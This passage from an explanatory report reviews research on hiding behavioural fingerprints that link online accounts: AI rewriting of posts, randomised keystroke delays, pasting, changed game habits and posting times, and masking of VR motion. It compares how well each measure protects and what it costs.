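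Desai and colleagues used one of Google's commercial models for their rewrites, so their results show how much protection a writer can get by trusting a provider with the original text. Nobody has run the same test with a model small enough to run on a home computer.

### Whether uniform AI prose gives cover

If everyone wrote with the same few models, individual style might matter less. Desai and colleagues cite several studies that found growing similarity in AI writing. Writing with AI has also become more common, and another study they cite classified 31% of the text in a filtered sample of the web from August 2026 as AI-generated.

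How much cover this gives depends on how common AI-written text is on the site. Pangram labelled 49% of the public journal reviews as AI-written, so an AI-written review is unremarkable there. It labelled only 28 of the 1,258 Reddit comments (2%) as AI-written, so two accounts that both post polished AI prose on those forums would share an uncommon habit. The Reddit sample left out accounts that looked like bots, so the true share may be higher.

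AI prose can also reveal which company's model produced it. Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98% of texts that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had written from scratch, though it rarely identified the exact model. Millions of people use each company's models, so two accounts using the same company's models is, on its own, weak evidence that they share an owner. Consistently using different companies' models may suggest separate owners, but one person could easily use a different company's model for each account.

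The RUPTA results suggest that rewriting everyone's posts with the same model isn't enough to make their accounts indistinguishable. After the system rewrote the posts of all 250 people, LUAR still ranked the right person in its top eight 98 to 100% of the time when given 16 posts. The rewritten prose was similar from person to person, but the posts still covered each person's own debts, illnesses and family. LUAR probably relied partly on this subject matter, which it separates poorly from style and which RUPTA was meant to preserve.

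## Hiding typing rhythm and play patterns

Rewriting a post doesn't hide how its author types or plays. Software can disguise typing and body movement before an observer sees them, and researchers have measured how well this works. People can also change their own habits, but very few researchers have tested how well that works.

### Delaying keystrokes

PasswordsCon's *The Privacy Risk Of Behavioral Profiling* (2015) shows that typing rhythm can link a person's visits to a site even if they hide their network address. Its author trained a demonstration site to recognise their typing in the Tor Browser, which conceals the user's address, then visited in Chrome without Tor, and the site recognised them. The test involved only one person and one site, but it led a colleague to write Keyboard Privacy, a browser extension that alters the timing of keystrokes.

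A program can't pass on a key press before it happens, so all it can do is delay it. Monaco and Tappert (2016), in *Obfuscating Keystroke Time Intervals to Avoid Identification and Impersonation*, give each press and release its own random delay:

δₙ = a random value between max(δₙ₋₁ − τₙ, 0) and Δ

Here δₙ is the delay of the current event, δₙ₋₁ is the delay of the previous event, τₙ is the real time between the two events, and Δ is the longest delay allowed. The lower limit keeps the events in order, so that "the" can't arrive as "teh".

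The table applies this rule to heron_41's typing of "the" from the earlier example, with Δ at 100. All times are in milliseconds.

| Event | Real time | Shortest allowed delay | Delay chosen | Time the site sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t pressed | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| t released | 102 | 0 | 15 | 117 |
| h pressed | 150 | 0 | 95 | 245 |
| h released | 234 | 11 | 40 | 274 |
| e pressed | 272 | 2 | 70 | 342 |
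| e released | 355 | 0 | 30 | 385 |

The owner held "t" for 102 milliseconds, but the site records 37. The Manhattan distance between heron_41 and quietmill rises from 27 to 277, so the stranger, at 145, now looks like the better match.

Random delays give less protection as the observer collects more typing, so they protect a long-established account less than a new one. Delays of up to 100 milliseconds typically change a single dwell time (how long a key is held down) by about 40 milliseconds, but they lengthen some dwell times and shorten others. Over 100 presses of the same key, the average changes by only about 4 milliseconds, unless dwell times often reach the lower limit.

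### Lag and protection

Monaco and Tappert tested the rule on recordings of 110 people typing a short passphrase, 101 copying sentences and 127 answering open questions. The longer samples had about 123 characters each. The table shows how often a program picked the right person from the group.

| Longest delay (ms) | Average delay (ms) | Passphrase | Copied text | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
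| 0 | 0 | 55% | 86% | 71% |
| 50 | 26 | 41% | 79% | 62% |
| 100 | 54–55 | 27% | 67% | 51% |
| 200 | 123–129 | 16% | 53% | 36% |
| 500 | 391–404 | 12% | 46% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 872–891 | 11% | 44% | 28% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 200 milliseconds of delay. Even with an average delay of nearly a second, which would make typing very unpleasant, the program identified 28% of free-text samples, about 35 times the rate of random guessing. Monaco and Tappert's summary says that a 25-millisecond average delay reduces accuracy by 20%, though the reductions in the table range from 8% for copied text to 25% for passphrases.

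They also tried choosing the intervals between events directly instead of the delays. For passphrases, this gave more protection for the same lag. For free text, which is closer to forum posts, it gave less protection at an average lag of about 0.4 seconds. Raising the average lag to 3.8 seconds reduced identification to 18%.

In these tests, Monaco and Tappert both trained and tested the program on altered typing. They did not test what happens when someone protects only one account. If quietmill's owner had typed normally on that account for years, an observer might find heron_41's altered typing harder to match to quietmill's. But the observer could add random delays to the old quietmill recordings before comparing the two.

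### kloak and browser extensions

kloak applies the delay rule on Linux computers. It takes control of the keyboard, holds each event briefly and passes it on through a virtual keyboard, so every program receives the altered timing. This also helps against someone watching network traffic, since some search boxes send data after every key press. vmonaco's original *kloak* page now directs users to a version maintained by the developers of Whonix, an operating system that sends its internet traffic through Tor.

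Whonix's *kloak* page says the default maximum delay of 100 milliseconds reduces identification accuracy by about 20 to 30%. That agrees with the results for longer texts above, where accuracy fell by 22 and 28%. The identification program still identified about half the free-text samples, so the default makes a match less certain but doesn't prevent it. The page also warns that kloak does not hide writing style, how a person edits a draft, or how fast a held-down key repeats.

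*Keystroke Dynamics Anonymization System* (Migdal and Rosenberger, 2019) describes a Firefox extension that can replace the real release time of each key with one 2 milliseconds after the press, which removes all information about how long the key was held. It can also delay reporting each press until the screen next refreshes, normally within a sixtieth of a second, so the user notices no lag. In tests with short fixed phrases, replacing only the release times raised the equal error rate by 4 to 12 percentage points, from starting values of 14 to 25%.

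Stronger protection again required random delays. Migdal and Rosenberger also tried forcing a minimum gap between key presses, but the lag built up whenever someone typed quickly. They found that Keyboard Privacy usually gave less protection for the same maximum lag. By default, Keyboard Privacy started only after the page had loaded, so a site's script could record keys first.

A browser can instead make its clock less precise, as Tor Browser does. Migdal and Rosenberger found that rounding the times could raise or lower the error rate, depending on how coarse the rounding was, but they did not test Tor Browser's setting. They suggest delaying mouse events in the same way as keystrokes, but did not try it. A review by Hanisch, Arias-Cabarcos and colleagues (2021), *Privacy-Protecting Techniques for Behavioral Biometric Data*, found that no study of protecting touchscreen data met its criteria.

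### Writing elsewhere and pasting

Pasting in a post written offline removes more timing information than any of these delays, because it hides pauses and corrections as well as typing rhythm.

Pasting in text written elsewhere hides its typing rhythm from the site, but not its writing style or the facts it contains. The site can still record when the text arrives and how the pointer moves. The account owner also has to avoid typing in the site's search box or making small corrections after pasting. Writing in an online editor exposes the typing rhythm to that editor's operator, and a program that records keys on the owner's computer captures it wherever the owner types the text.

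Some sites block pasting into password fields. PasswordsCon suggests that they may do this to collect typing rhythm, but offers no evidence. None of the typing studies described here measured how much pasting reduces account linking.

Both pasting and delays can make a user stand out. Monaco and Tappert say a major limitation is that a site could easily detect the only person using a delay tool. If two accounts on a small forum both release every key after exactly 2 milliseconds, which no ordinary typist does, that pattern may link them more strongly than their natural rhythm would. Migdal and Rosenberger therefore recommend that everyone use the same settings, since an unusual delay would further narrow the set of possible users.

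Pasting is much more common, so it is weaker evidence of identity. If, for example, 5% of a forum's members paste nearly all their posts, the fact that two accounts both do so gives a likelihood ratio of at most 20 in favor of one person running both.

### Changing habits in games

Software can't disguise a chess player's moves without changing the game, so players have to play differently. The obvious first change is to their openings, since the programs described earlier relied heavily on them.

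A player who changes openings may still be identifiable, because the chess network could recognise most very active amateurs from their later moves alone. But those games began with the players' usual openings, so the result doesn't show whether the network would recognise someone who had deliberately changed theirs. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) points out that style may depend on the opponent, the opening and the stage of the game, and that researchers could model each part separately. An observer could likewise compare only endgames.

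McIlroy-Young and colleagues say their findings could help a player with several accounts find countermeasures, but they did not test any. Playing fewer games may be the simplest countermeasure. In their earlier study, the program identified players less accurately from ten games than from 100, especially when it was given only the later moves.

In StarCraft II, a player could assign armies to different hotkeys. This would change the pattern measured by a program that counts each key separately, but might not affect one that compares only how often the player uses their favourite key, whatever its number. The player would also have to give up well-practised reactions. Splitting play unevenly between accounts already made them harder to match, and takes no extra effort if the second account is only for occasional games.

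Changing key settings in Dota 2 would move items to different inventory positions, one of the clues researchers used. Choosing another character or role would also change the items and match statistics. Mouse habits might stay the same after either change, but the study kept the character constant, so its results don't show whether they would. In shooting games, a different mouse sensitivity would alter the recorded movements, though an observer might be able to rescale them.

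No study covered here asked players to hide their identity and then measured whether a program could still recognise them. Any estimate of how much these changes help is therefore a guess based on which habits made recognition easy.

### Changing activity times

A forum member can write a post in the evening and publish it the next morning. If heron_41's owner published posts at random times spread evenly over the day, the distance between the two activity profiles in the earlier example would rise from 14 to about 31. But few people post equally often at every hour, so the new pattern could itself attract attention. Publishing everything at nine each morning would look just as odd.

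Delaying posts works poorly in a fast conversation, and it can't hide when someone plays a live match. The site may also have a record of when the owner logged in and saved the draft. The studies of activity profiles tested ordinary behaviour, so they don't show how well deliberately changing one's schedule works.

### Adding noise to movement in virtual reality

A virtual-reality headset can send altered movements to a game instead of the real ones. MetaGuard, introduced in *Going Incognito in the Metaverse* (2022), adds random noise to measurements such as height and arm span. It uses differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much a published value can reveal about the true one. In the original tests, it reduced identification by up to 96%.

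Those tests underestimated what an attacker could do. In *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a stronger network on recordings of the rhythm game Beat Saber. After training on more than three hours of play per person, it could pick the right player out of 500 with 84% accuracy from 30 seconds of data on one hand's rotation. MetaGuard leaves rotations unchanged, and its mathematical guarantee covers only the measurements it alters.

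Nair and colleagues then built a replacement, deep motion masking. One network learns to recognise what a player is doing, and another learns to recognise who is playing. A third network alters the movements to disguise the player without changing how the action looks. It draws new random numbers for each session to give the player a different apparent identity.

The table shows how often three identification programs picked the right person out of 1,000. "Unaware" means the program had learned from unaltered recordings, and "adapted" means it had learned from altered ones.

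| Identification program | No protection | MetaGuard, unaware | MetaGuard, adapted | Masking, unaware | Masking, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues' method | 90.3% | 57.4% | 79.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Nair and colleagues' earlier method | 91.0% | 67.0% | 84.3% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| New network | 96.5% | 81.3% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0.1% |

MetaGuard gave almost no protection against the new network once it had adapted. Masking reduced the same network's performance to chance, but partly because the masking was trained against a network of the same design. The other two programs still did 12 to 35 times better than chance.

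These results may not hold for account linking. The adapted programs learned from one masked session per person, on the assumption that nothing else connected a player's sessions. A lasting account name does connect them, so an observer could collect hundreds of masked sessions from each of two accounts and look for what stays the same.

An observer with old, unaltered recordings could also run them through the masking program many times and learn what survives. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) found that tests on faces and walking had greatly overstated protection, and they recommend training attackers on altered data in this way. For example, if a program always shuffles the squares of a photograph in the same order, an ordinary face recogniser fails, but anyone who knows the order can undo the shuffling. *MIRAGE* (2026), a newer method for hiding identity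 in body movements, uses an attacker trained on altered data for its main privacy result.

Many studies still don't test defences against attackers who know about them. In their review of motion privacy, Ibragimov and colleagues found that 26 of 50 papers on defences tested only attackers who were unaware of the protection. Only five tested both aware and unaware attackers.

Simpler changes to the data seem to offer little protection against an observer who has enough of it. In *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification* (2024), adding noise, lowering the frame rate, rounding the values or keeping only one dimension still left every session identifiable.

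### Effects on play

Nair and colleagues asked 182 people, most of them experienced Beat Saber players, to find the altered recording in sets of four. They picked masked recordings only slightly more often than they wrongly picked unaltered ones. They picked recordings altered by MetaGuard nearly three times as often as masked ones. Software could still spot masked recordings almost perfectly, so masking has the same weakness as altered typing if few people use it.

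In a simulation using 1,000 Beat Saber recordings, masking changed scores by an average of 0.7% and the distance between a sword's cut and the centre of the block by about 6.5 centimetres. Changes of this size might not matter in a casual conversation, but they could in a competition or when controlling a machine. Nobody actually played with masking switched on, and the system was trained only on Beat Saber.

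Checking a VR leaderboard for cheating requires players' real movements. In *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?*, Ibragimov and Ragan (2026) therefore propose that the leaderboard verify the score first and publish only an altered recording. They showed 286 people recordings altered by 1 to 11 centimetres, using noise, smoothing or a lower frame rate. People's judgments of the altered recordings explained their willingness to share them much better than the distance in centimetres alone.

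People could also try to change how they move, such as how they walk. Only three of the 50 defences in Ibragimov and colleagues' review work before the headset records anything. In the eight-week classroom study, Miller and colleagues did not tell students which movements identified them, so the results don't show whether people could avoid recognition by changing those movements.

### Costs and observers

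The measures differ in what they cost and in who can still see the original behaviour.

| Measure | Who applies it | Main cost | Who sees less | Who may still see the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key delays | User | Lag | Sites and their scripts | A recorder inside the keyboard |
| Less precise clock | Browser maker | Less accurate timing for web pages | Sites and their scripts | Other programs on the computer |
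| Pasting | User | An extra step | The site receiving the post | The program used for writing |
| New openings, keys or roles | Player | Weaker play | Game company and readers of its records | Nobody, but old habits may remain |
| Delayed posting | User | Slow replies | Readers of the forum | The site |
| Altering live movement | Headset maker, app developer or user | Less precision | Game servers and other players | The headset maker |
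| Altering stored movement | Leaderboard | Less faithful replays | People who download recordings later | The leaderboard |

Users who don't trust a site or headset maker are safest with measures they control. But a change made by a browser or headset maker reaches everyone who uses the product, so the few people who care most about hiding don't stand out.

None of these measures changes data that observers already have. More than 100,000 people have uploaded movement recordings to BeatLeader, the public Beat Saber leaderboard, and researchers have copied many of those recordings into datasets. If the leaderboard began altering its recordings now, those copies would stay the same.
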